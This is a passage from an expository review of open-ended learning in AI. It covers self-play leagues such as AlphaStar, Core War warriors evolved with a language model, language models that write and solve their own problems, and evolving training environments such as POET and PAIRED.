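DeepMind developed a more elaborate remedy for StarCraft II, a video game in which players run an economy and command an army while seeing only part of what their opponent does. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how their program AlphaStar trained in a league of 12 agents with different jobs:

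- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, played the league's past and present members. They met the opponents that beat them most often more frequently than the others.
- Three "main exploiters" played only the current main agents and looked for weaknesses in them.
- Six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The agents regularly saved copies of themselves as future opponents, and over 44 days the league accumulated almost 900 players. The researchers periodically reset the exploiters to an early state to encourage variety. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the game's official server.

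The league does not appear to have gone in circles. At each point in training, the researchers calculated which mixture of players would be hardest to exploit, and it consisted mostly of recent ones. In smaller tests, plain self-play also produced highly rated agents, but those agents were more likely to lose to their own earlier versions. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, concludes that self-play alone was not enough for a game like StarCraft. However, the additional types of agent significantly increase the computation needed for training, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

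AlphaStar also depended on human data. Its agents began by imitating recorded human games, and imitation alone made them better than 84% of human players. Later training penalized them for departing from that style of play. Vinyals and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of steps needed to use them well. An opponent can make aircraft worth learning, but the agent still has to discover how to use them.

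Fictitious play is one case of a general method that Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call policy-space response oracles. It begins with a random policy for each player and then repeats three steps:

1. Play the existing policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture $\sigma$, which specifies how often to use each existing policy as an opponent.
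3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from the mixture, and add it to the collection.

If $U(\pi,\pi')$ is the average result of policy $\pi$ against $\pi'$, the third step looks for

$$\pi_{\text{new}} \approx \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim\sigma}\left[U(\pi,\pi')\right]$$

If the mixture contains only the latest policy, training goes in circles in rock-paper-scissors. An equal mixture gives fictitious play. A third option is the Nash equilibrium of the table. If best replies are exact and the game has two players with opposed interests and finitely many strategies, this option always reaches an equilibrium of the whole game, but it may have to add every strategy to the table first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

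The opponents do not learn during the third step, so the learner faces a fixed environment until the next policy joins the collection. In a finite game, the procedure can also reach an equilibrium, where no new policy can improve on the old ones. Researchers are still extending the procedure. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), for example, uses large language models to generate the policies.

### Fewer styles among stronger players

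How much variety rivals can offer each other depends on the game. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of styles that beat one another in a cycle. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players lose on purpose, widest among fairly weak players, and narrow again at the top.

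"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can have an enormous number of strategies between the weakest and the strongest. If each player can send the other $n$ bits of information before either a win or a loss becomes impossible, then the game contains a cycle of at least $2^n$ strategies, rounded down, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, every strategy has a number. Two players announce their numbers through their early moves, look up which of them should win, and play accordingly. In Go, each player can send about 1,000 bits by choosing the order in which to place stones on one half of the board, and can still lose afterwards by resigning. Go therefore has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Nobody would play these strategies to win, but they show how long an agent could keep changing its strategy without getting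 better.

Czarnecki and colleagues examined the rest of the shape by generating about 1,000 players for each of several games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go on a 3 by 3 board. For StarCraft II, they used players from AlphaStar's training. They found the mixture of players that nobody could exploit, set those players aside as the top group, and repeated the process with the rest. In the games that people play, the groups were largest at medium skill and shrank towards the top.

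They then simulated training in these samples, requiring each new player to beat a fixed-size group of earlier players on average. With small groups, training kept cycling without making progress. Once a group was large enough to cover the styles at its level, training reached the strongest players in almost every case.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues conclude from this work that arms races alone produce limited innovation. They argue that in games with two opposed sides, an agent's experience becomes less novel as its skill grows. But an agent that meets fewer styles of play at each skill level may still have many levels left to reach. A Go program can keep finding stronger play for a very long time even if its strongest rivals all play alike.

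The pattern also has exceptions, such as Blotto, where two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. Stronger play in Blotto requires mixing more and more strategies, because an opponent can exploit any predictable division. A developer who wants competing agents to keep surprising one another could choose games like this, but the added variety may teach them very little because Blotto's strategies are mostly rearrangements of the same few numbers.

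### Digital Red Queen

A more recent experiment applies self-play to Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer with 8,000 memory cells. Each cell holds one instruction, and a warrior can overwrite any of them, including its own. It wins by making its opponents crash, for instance by placing an invalid instruction where they are about to execute it. The game can in principle run any computation, so its strategies are much less limited than those of hide-and-seek.

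In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and modify warriors. The method is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. It starts with one warrior, $w_0$. In round $t$, it searches for the warrior with the highest average score in battles against $w_0$ and the champions of all earlier rounds. The best one it finds becomes the new champion, $w_t$.

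A battle between $N$ warriors awards $N$ points at a constant rate, split equally among the warriors still running. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5.

Within a round, the search keeps a grid of warriors, sorted by how much memory they use and how many processes they start. It picks one at random, uses the language model to change it, and keeps the result if it beats the warrior already in its cell of the grid. This preserves unusual warriors that may lead to better ones later. The search did significantly worse when it kept only the best warrior, especially in later rounds.

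The first experiment ran a single round of search against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the resulting specialists beat 89.1% of the human warriors and beat or tied with 283 (96.3%). But a typical specialist beat or tied with only 27.9%, because it had learned to deal with one opponent. Warriors that the language model wrote without any search did much worse, beating 1.7% on average.

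Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-designed warriors unseen in training. On average, later champions beat or tied with more of them. One champion, which the researchers selected as an example, beat 80.1% of the human-designed warriors and tied with another 4.4%. Champions also improved when they faced only the latest few opponents, but facing up to ten earlier champions instead of one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

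Champions from the 96 runs also became more alike in which human warriors they did well or badly against, although their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The tendency was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. It still counts against the idea that rivalry keeps opening up new directions, since arms races with different starting points moved towards one general-purpose way of playing.

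Change within each run slowed too, partly because each new opponent makes up a smaller share of the opposition. To see why, suppose a warrior's score $J_t(w)$ is its average result $f$ against the first $t$ opponents. Adding another opponent, $w_t$, changes the score by

$$J_{t+1}(w) - J_t(w) = \frac{f(w,w_t) - J_t(w)}{t+1}$$

If results range from −1 to 1, the tenth opponent changes any warrior's score by at most 0.2, and the hundredth by at most 0.02. This formula is a simplification, because the warriors in the experiment all fought in the same battle, but Kumar and colleagues describe the same effect. Training against only the latest opponent can change the task completely each round but risks cycling. Using the full history prevents most cycles, but the task then changes less and less each round. AlphaStar's main agents partly avoided this trade-off by playing their most difficult opponents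 more often.

Total change can keep growing without limit even as each change gets smaller, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. According to the curves that Kumar and colleagues fitted to their results, a run would need exponentially many rounds to settle completely. Sigaud and colleagues might still count such slow change as open-ended, but Zhu and Van Roy would not.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of adaptive opponents. The specialists faced one opponent for one round, while later champions faced more opponents and came from longer searches. A comparison search against the same number of varied but fixed opponents would show how much adaptation contributed.

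### Cooperation and games with more than two sides

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think compounding innovation may be impossible in games with two opposed sides. With more players or partly shared interests, agents can form the kinds of relationships these researchers see as a source of novelty.

Some early experiments point in this direction. Leibo and colleagues describe a method called Malthusian reinforcement learning, in which successful groups grow and so create more competition for limited resources. This competition pushed agents out of mediocre habits in which leading single-agent methods remained stuck. In another simulation they cite, some agents learned to punish those who took too much of a shared resource. These results show that groups can escape particular traps, but not that they can keep producing new challenges.

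Cooperation can also remove the pressure to change. Once partners have a routine that works, each may have nothing to gain by departing from it alone. Lanctot and colleagues found that agents that learned independently in the same world adapted too closely to the agents they trained with and coped poorly with others. The problem was worse when agents could see less of their surroundings. In hide-and-seek, two hiders locked 25% more boxes than one, and three locked 36% more, so teamwork helped the hiders defend themselves, but the seekers created the need for that defence.

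Larger groups are also harder to train systematically. With $K$ policies for each of $n$ players, the table of results has $K^n$ entries, so 20 policies per player means 400 entries for two players and 160,000 for four. And a reply to one equilibrium may work badly if the other players settle on a different one.

*Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) trained teams of StarCraft units to fight together in battles selected with a language model rather than created by competing agents. After each stage of training, the model, which can process video, was given recordings of the team and recommended the next battle from an existing set. In one case the team had won no games but had gained a clear advantage in numbers before losing it. After more practice on the same battle, as the model recommended, the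 win rate rose to about 80%. Overall, the method produced better curricula than either choosing battles by numerical scores or using the same model without video.

The teammates were all learning, but the video model determined what they practised next. Pantè and colleagues did not test whether the teammates would have kept giving one another new tasks without the model, so the experiment provides no evidence for or against the idea that cooperation will produce endless novelty.

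### Whether other learners are enough

An improving opponent effectively keeps a task at the right difficulty, but it doesn't guarantee variety. Every successful system here had another source of variety. Hide-and-seek had movable objects and random layouts, AlphaStar had human games, and Digital Red Queen had a language model with some prior knowledge of programming. Rock-paper-scissors has no such source, and its players either repeat themselves or reach an equilibrium.

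Other learners have therefore not been enough to produce open-ended novelty in these games. A richer game might keep rivals learning for much longer, and no finite experiment can rule that out. But if the game's richness determines how long they keep learning, adding more rivals to a simple game will not help for long.

None of this shows whether other learners are necessary, as the strong form of the claim holds. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that their argument for varied opponents also applies to a single agent in varied environments. An agent that has to do better across a wide enough collection of tasks can't improve on one by getting worse at the rest, whether or not the tasks include an opponent.

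## Language models that set their own problems

In a board game, the rules limit what an opponent can do and determine who won. Mathematics and coding problems usually have no opponent, so since 2025 several research groups have had language models write problems for themselves. The model writes a problem as the proposer, then attempts it as the solver. A verifier, which can be a program or the model itself, checks the attempt.

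### One model in two roles

A language model can both propose questions and solve them because both tasks consist of producing text. The prompt determines which role it takes, and each role has its own reward. The solver is rewarded for correct answers. The proposer's reward is harder to design, because it could write impossible questions if rewarded whenever the solver failed, or trivial ones if rewarded whenever the solver succeeded.

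A common solution is to reward questions that the solver gets right about half the time. If $p$ is the solver's success rate, the proposer earns

$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The reward is highest, at 1, for a question with $p = 0.5$. It falls to $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ for a hard question with $p = 0.1$ or an easy one with $p = 0.9$, and to 0 for questions that the solver always or never answers correctly.

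R-Zero, a method from 2025, uses a reward of this shape. It starts with two copies of the same model and trains them in turn. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe how it works:

1. The proposer writes questions, and the solver answers each one several times.
2. The most common answer counts as correct, and the share of answers that match it serves as $p$.
3. Training rewards the proposer for questions with $p$ near one half, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch.
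4. The updated proposer writes a new set of questions. The solver trains on those of medium difficulty and earns reward for giving the most common answer.

People write none of the questions or answers. In tests by Li and colleagues, R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 42.6% to 49.1% on seven sets of math problems. But $p$ measures how often the solver agrees with itself, not how often it is right. A badly worded question can split the solver's answers just as a hard one does, and the proposer gets the same reward for both.

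*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having Python check the answers. Each task has a program, an input and an output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds 1 turns the input 3 into the output 7. The solver might have to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or work out the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs the program to check the solver's answer, and also screens out programs that don't work.

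A single model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer sees some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. Its reward is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always fails or always succeeds. A task with $p = 0.1$ earns 0.9, and one with $p = 0.5$ earns 0.5. This favours the hardest tasks that the solver can sometimes do, whereas R-Zero favours tasks of medium difficulty.

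Although the models trained only on coding tasks, their average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 percentage points for a general model with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 for a version specialised in code. Across mathematics and coding together, Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on human-selected problems. Neither Absolute Zero nor R-Zero used human tasks in this stage of training, but both started with models that had already learned from a great deal of human writing.

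### How the loops stall

When Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for five iterations, its score peaked at 49.1% in the third and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, close to where it started. The questions had become repetitive. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified 71% of new questions as equivalent to an earlier one, and later 84%. R-Zero's penalty for repetition did not prevent this because it compares only the wording of questions in the current batch. Questions with different wording can require the same calculation, such as a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels.

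*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* reports that most of the narrowing in R-Zero's proposer happened between the first and second iterations. The proposer's accuracy on its own questions also fell, from 56–81% in the first iteration, depending on the version of the experiment, to about 32–39% in the last.

Wang and colleagues developed a way to detect a stall before accuracy falls. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then test how well it predicts the next round's. Let $D_t$ be the data from round $t$, and $\bar\ell(D)$ the average surprise per token when the small model trained on round $t-1$ reads data $D$. The "learnable information gain" of round $t$ is

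$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

For example, if the old data has an average surprise of 1.0 and the new data 1.3, the gain is 0.3. The gain is about zero if the new round closely resembles the last one.

In Wang and colleagues' 15-round run with Qwen3-4B-Base, the gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4. They date the decline from round 9, but accuracy had already fallen to 38.3% in round 8, and by round 15 it was 28.9%. Between rounds 4 and 15, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Wang and colleagues think that once the data stop changing, the model mainly trains on answers it was already likely to give, so it gradually stops giving correct but unusual ones.

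They introduce this run as R-Zero, but their results list the same figures under a "vanilla" loop without R-Zero's reward or question selection. Their separate R-Zero run lasted longer, peaking at 48.7% in round 9 and ending at 44.3%.

Accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell with all six methods tested. In each case, the gain dropped below a tenth of its first value between one and four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once the gain had stayed that low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds and 47.2% at the best possible stopping points. Using held-out problems to decide when to stop gave 47.0%, but this requires problems with known answers.

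The measure can miss a stall. Unlike epiplexity, it doesn't separate useful structure from noise, so a round of random text would score highly because the small model would predict it poorly. It also compares each round only with the one before, so a proposer that alternated between two kinds of question could appear to keep producing something new. A gain near zero is therefore stronger evidence of a stall than a high gain is of continued progress.

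### A third role that judges the problems

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer loop to prove as many as possible of 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean. Most were existing problems, from school to undergraduate level, that had been translated into Lean automatically. The researchers filtered out easy problems and those that appeared to be false.

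Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role called the Guide, which judges the quality of the proposer's problems. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that had already trained on Lean proofs. Each round has four steps:

1. For every statement not yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each original statement and each new one, and Lean checks the proofs.
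3. The Guide scores the new statements.
4. Training updates the solver and the proposer, but not the Guide.

The proposer's reward is the product of a difficulty score and the Guide's score. If the solver proves a new statement in a share $s$ of its attempts, the difficulty score is $1-s$. It is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide's score is

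$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\left(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\right)$$

Relevance to the original statement runs from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the statement includes unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is 0.

Suppose the solver proves a new statement in two of eight attempts, so its difficulty score is 0.75. If its relevance is 4, its complexity is 1 and it has no unnecessary assumptions, the Guide's score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the product of the two scores is 4.5. An equally difficult statement with a very convoluted conclusion would score 0.

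After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the statements than a 671-billion-parameter version of it did with four attempts at each. This comparison favours the smaller model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each statement while learning from its successes.

The proposer's value is clearer from a comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same statements. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate how many statements each method would eventually prove. Self-Guided Self-Play passed the estimated limit of ordinary training in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated limit was 7% higher. By 8 million attempts, it had also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that ordinary training had not proved in 4 million attempts.

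The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time.

Without the Guide, the proposer's statements became much worse. More than 80% had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the originals, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many of these statements, but they did little to help it prove the originals. Even so, the solver kept most of its gains. The estimated limit fell only from 67.1% to 65.5%, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points.

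When the proposer was frozen, the solver quickly mastered the kinds of statements the proposer wrote, and fewer and fewer of them were useful for training. The solver did worse than with a proposer that kept learning, even one without a Guide, but better than with ordinary training.

In one version without a Guide, the proposer had to write interesting theorems without seeing the unproved statements. It learned to write many statements that were difficult for the solver, and Lean checked every proof, but the solver did no better on the unproved statements than with ordinary training. Another version without a Guide, in which the proposer could see the unproved statements, did well, so those statements must have accounted for the difference.

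The solver can also cause training to stall. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with a different algorithm, its attempts at each problem became nearly identical, so it tended to solve a problem every time or never. The proposer then received almost no reward and could not learn which problems to write.

### Diversity, capacity and outside information

Li and colleagues have tried to prevent stalls by making the proposer's questions more varied. Their method, R-Diverse, stores questions from earlier iterations and penalises new ones that resemble them. To compare the underlying reasoning, it uses a separate language model to turn each question into a short program that solves it, so the puzzles about rabbits and cars look alike.

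With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model improved in all five iterations and reached 52.6%. Its questions also became harder. The solver from the first iteration correctly answered 55% of that iteration's questions, but only 41% of those from the fifth. Li and colleagues found that removing the memory penalty lowered the final score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it by 2.1. But in the 15-round tests by Wang and colleagues, R-Diverse peaked at 49.9% in round 8 and ended at 45.5%, so diversity pressure seems to delay the decline but not prevent it.

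Vocabulary dropout is a simpler way to vary the questions. It bans the proposer from using a randomly chosen set of tokens in each batch, so the proposer can't rely on the same phrases every time. Banning 25% of tokens raised the final average of an 8-billion-parameter model from 39.4% to 43.8%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, banning 15% helped slightly, but banning 25% made the result worse than no ban, at 36.5%.

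The researchers also took the larger model's last set of questions, kept those whose answers another model confirmed, and trained a new model on them. It scored 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for a model trained on confirmed questions from ordinary R-Zero, so the new questions were themselves better.

The table compares remedies that researchers have tested on mathematics problems. The averages cover different sets of problems, so they are comparable only within a row.

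| Remedy | Model size | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse, compared with R-Zero after five iterations | 4 billion | 42.9% | 52.6% |
| Vocabulary dropout, 25% of tokens | 8 billion | 39.4% | 43.8% |
| Vocabulary dropout, 15% of tokens | 4 billion | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| Stopping when information gain stays low, average of six methods | 4 billion | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| Adding outside questions after stopping | 4 billion | 53.6% | 55.7% |

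Liu and colleagues argue that a loop also needs a growing model, because a fixed one can absorb only a limited amount of structure. The model could gain parameters or spend longer reasoning about each problem. Their experiments did not test this, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Larger models gained more in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. This doesn't show that larger models would keep improving for longer. Enlarging only the proposer may not help much. In the vocabulary dropout experiments, pairing an 8-billion-parameter proposer with a 4-billion-parameter solver gave 38.8%, compared with 38.3% when both had 4 billion.

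As a third remedy, Liu and colleagues propose bringing in outside information. They want the proposer to search for documents related to the solver's current mistakes and write questions about them. They argue that a fixed collection of documents would be too difficult for the solver at first and too familiar later.

Wang and colleagues tested a simpler version. Once the information gain stayed low, they stopped using the proposer and took only the questions from public mathematics collections, leaving the model to supply its own answers. The best selection method chose questions that resembled those the model had been getting wrong but differed from its recent training data. This raised the average by 2.1 points (last row of the table), which is consistent with their theorem on closed loops.

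### Games with fixed rules

In *SPIRAL*, the model plays both sides of three games instead of writing problems. The games are noughts and crosses, poker with a three-card deck, and a simple negotiation. The opponent's moves create new situations, and the rules ensure that every game is valid and has a clear result.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 400 steps, with 128 samples per step, and tested it on eight sets of reasoning problems unrelated to the games. Its average score rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%, and a copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached 39.7%. Training against fixed opponents did not produce the same continued improvement, which suggests that having an opponent that improves with the learner was important.

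Self-play also needed a correction for games that favour one side, such as noughts and crosses, where the player who goes first is more likely to win. SPIRAL keeps a running average of the results for each side of each game and rewards the model for doing better than that average. If the first player's average is 0.4 and the second's is −0.4, a win worth 1 counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps.

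The researchers found examples of the model applying habits from the games to mathematics, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values. The games can't supply novelty for long. Perfect play in noughts and crosses always ends in a draw, and game theorists have solved the three-card poker game. The experiment therefore shows that a small game can bring out widely useful skills, but not that continued play would keep improving them.

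The vocabulary dropout paper suggests why rules might help. In a game, an opponent can remain challenging only by playing better. A proposer that writes in ordinary language can instead find a few templates that confuse the solver, without getting better at writing useful problems. The paper's method randomly bans tokens in an attempt to impose some of the limits that a game's rules provide, but this doesn't separate good questions from bad ones.

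### What the novelty depends on

The methods differ in what they rely on besides the model's earlier training.

| Method | Second role | Verifier | Outside material |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Trained proposer | The solver's most common answer | None |
| Absolute Zero | Trained proposer | Python | None |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Trained proposer, with a frozen Guide | Lean | 3,323 statements to prove |
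| SPIRAL | Opponent that shares the model | Rules of the game | Three existing games |
| Wang and colleagues' final stage | None | The solver's most common answer | Public mathematics questions |

The verifier affects how much a model can learn from its own attempts. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and ranked verifiers from formal proof checkers, the most reliable, to a model's unaided judgement of itself. They observe that the strongest examples of self-improvement generally have the most reliable verifiers. However, a verifier only checks whether an answer is right. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, Lean accepted valid proofs of useless theorems, and the proposer needed the unproved statements to find useful theorems.

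Human judgement also shaped the Guide. Bailey and colleagues repeatedly read the proposer's problems, identified flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise those flaws. They expect that a frozen Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a problem useful will change as the solver improves.

Freezing the proposer slowed progress in Lean, and training against fixed opponents worked less well in SPIRAL, so the second role contributes something that a fixed source does not. This is evidence for the weak form of the claim, that other learners are the best source of novelty, if a second role of the same model counts as another learner. But these experiments only compared the source with a frozen version of itself. Deng and colleagues combined a frozen problem writer with a selection process that adapted to the solver, and their model did slightly better than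 one trained with R-Zero.

Wang and colleagues' final stage is harder to reconcile with the strong form, that only other learners can keep supplying novelty. The proposer and solver could both still learn, but each produced little that was new to the other, and a fixed collection of questions helped the model improve again. Defenders of the strong form can point out that people wrote those questions and that the collection would eventually run out too, but they would still have to explain why adding a second learner did not keep the original loop going.

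## Environments that are generated and evolved

A language model that writes problems is itself trained, so a defender of the claim can count it as another learner. Many programs that generate training environments are much simpler. One scatters blocks across a maze at random. Another makes small random changes to an obstacle course and keeps the versions that suit the learner. If programs like these can keep supplying new challenges, the premise that only other learners can do so is false.

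### Random levels

In random procedural generation, people write a program that turns random numbers into environments, called levels. The designers decide what can vary, such as the position of the walls in a maze, and the program picks a setting for each level. The experiments with random mazes and video games showed that an agent can keep learning for a long time even from levels made this way.

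The levels don't get harder as the agent improves, though, and some kinds hardly ever appear. If a program puts a block on each square of a maze with probability 1/4, a particular wall ten squares long appears in about one maze in a million, since $4^{10}$ is 1,048,576. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) reports that agents trained on randomly placed blocks never reached the goal in 50 attempts at each of two difficult mazes that a person had designed.

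Training on random levels looks better when the test levels are random too. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots to steer around obstacles. On new random levels, robots trained on random levels had about the same average success as those trained with more elaborate methods. The methods differed on the levels where each robot did worst. Random generation therefore prepares an agent well for typical levels but poorly for rare ones.

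The designers also limit what can ever appear. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* points out that a simulator with adjustable settings may cover a vast number of tasks, but all within the domain it was built to simulate.

### Terrains that evolve with the agents

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) made its obstacle courses harder as its learners improved. Each learner is a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross a course from left to right. It earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the robot reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

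POET starts with flat ground and a neural network with random settings that controls the robot. It then repeats five steps, some of them less often than others:

1. Once a network scores at least 200 on its terrain, POET may make altered copies of that terrain. It changes features such as the height of the stumps or the width of the gaps by small random steps.
2. POET tries the network on each copy and discards the copy if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it prefers those least like earlier terrains.
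3. Each new terrain gets its own network, copied from the parent terrain. To train a network, POET tries out 512 slightly altered versions of it and shifts its settings towards the versions that score best.
4. POET tests the networks on one another's terrains. If a visiting network does better than the resident one, a copy of the visitor replaces the resident.
5. When there are more than 20 active terrains, POET retires the oldest.

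Over 25,200 iterations, which took about 10 days on 256 processor cores, POET created and solved terrains that the same training algorithm could not solve directly. On three of these terrains, the best of five networks trained from scratch scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These networks had learned to stop in front of an obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. Wang and colleagues also tried a more conventional curriculum, which made flat ground gradually more like the target terrain. With the same computing as POET, it often reached the easier targets but not the harder ones.

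Much of POET's success came from transferring networks between terrains. In one run, the first network learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. At iteration 400, a copy of it began training on a terrain with small stumps. The crouch made it stumble, and several hundred iterations later it had learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred this network back to the flat terrain, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching network reached only 309 with the same amount of training. Without transfer, POET solved none of the terrains in the hardest class, which combine high stumps, wide gaps and rough ground.

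POET trains up to 20 networks at once, but they never compete or appear on the same terrain together. They were essential to each other as a source of solutions, because POET needed the exchange among them to solve the hardest terrains. A defender of the claim could cite that dependence, but the new challenges came from random changes and a filter.

Wang and colleagues note that in most systems with competing learners, only the opponent changes. They argue that no amount of co-evolution in a fixed task such as Go will produce a system that writes poetry or invents mathematics, so the environment has to change as well.

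### Counting novel environments

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) introduced the "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved", or ANNECS, to measure how long POET keeps producing something new. A terrain adds one to the count if it meets two conditions. When POET creates it, it must be neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every network the run has produced so far, which rules out terrains that an existing network can easily cross. POET must also solve it later, which rules out impossible terrains.

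Enhanced POET also replaced the original's terrain description, a short list of numbers such as the minimum and maximum height of the stumps, with a small neural network. The network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add parts to the network without limit, so in theory it can describe a landscape in any amount of detail.

Such landscapes have no list of features to compare, so the researchers needed another way to tell whether a terrain was new. They compare how well different agents do on it. POET ranks all its agents, past and present, by their score on a terrain and spreads the ranks evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. With five agents, the values are −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose one of them walks with a leg raised. This wastes energy on flat ground, where it comes last, but helps it step over high stumps, where it comes first. If the other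 four keep their order, each moves by one place, and the distance between the two terrains is

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 4 \times 0.25^2} \approx 1.12$$

If the ranking stays the same, the distance is zero, however different the terrains look.

The count for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 iterations. Each run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The rise was almost linear, though a little slower after 30,000 iterations. This is much faster than the logarithmic growth that Sigaud and colleagues would accept as open-ended, but runs of this length can't show that the growth would continue.

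Wang and colleagues think the original plateaued because its short list of obstacles allowed only a limited number of different terrains. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the enhanced version also had a new measure of novelty and a stricter rule for transfers. But when the researchers tried each of those changes with the old obstacles, the variety and difficulty of the terrains stayed the same, so the richer landscapes are the most likely explanation. They attribute the later slowing to harder terrains, which take longer to solve before they can produce new ones. They still expect new obstacle courses to run out eventually, because there is a limit to what this robot can physically cross.

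A rising count also doesn't mean that any single agent keeps getting more capable. Each of POET's networks specialises in its own terrain, so the count could rise while every network remained poor at most other terrains.

### Regret and a trained generator

POET's limits of 50 and 300 suit one robot and one scoring system. Dennis and colleagues wanted a measure of difficulty that would work anywhere, and chose regret, the gap between the best achievable score in an environment and the learner's own score. Nobody usually knows the best achievable score, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent that trains in the same environments. If $U_\theta$ is the score in environment $\theta$, the estimated regret is

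$$\text{regret}(\theta) = U_\theta(\text{second agent}) - U_\theta(\text{learner})$$

A third network builds the environments and receives the regret as its reward. In the maze experiments, it places the starting point, the goal and then the blocks, one at a time. If the second agent scores 0.8 in a maze and the learner scores 0.3, the builder's reward is 0.5. In an impossible maze both score zero, so the builder gets no reward. A builder rewarded only for making the learner fail would always choose the impossible maze.

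If agents score more for reaching the goal quickly, a builder rewarded for regret also does best with the easiest mazes that the learner can't yet solve. Suppose the learner fails in both a short maze and a long one, while the second agent scores 0.9 in the short one and 0.6 in the long one. The builder earns more from the short maze. Once the learner can solve it, the builder has to look for a harder one.

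The estimate works only if the second agent performs better than the first. If neither agent can solve a difficult but possible maze, the estimated regret is zero and the builder gets no reward for choosing that maze.

The paths through PAIRED's mazes grew longer during training. Its agents then solved the two difficult test mazes in 40% and 18% of attempts, compared with 10% and 0% for agents whose builder simply tried to make them fail.

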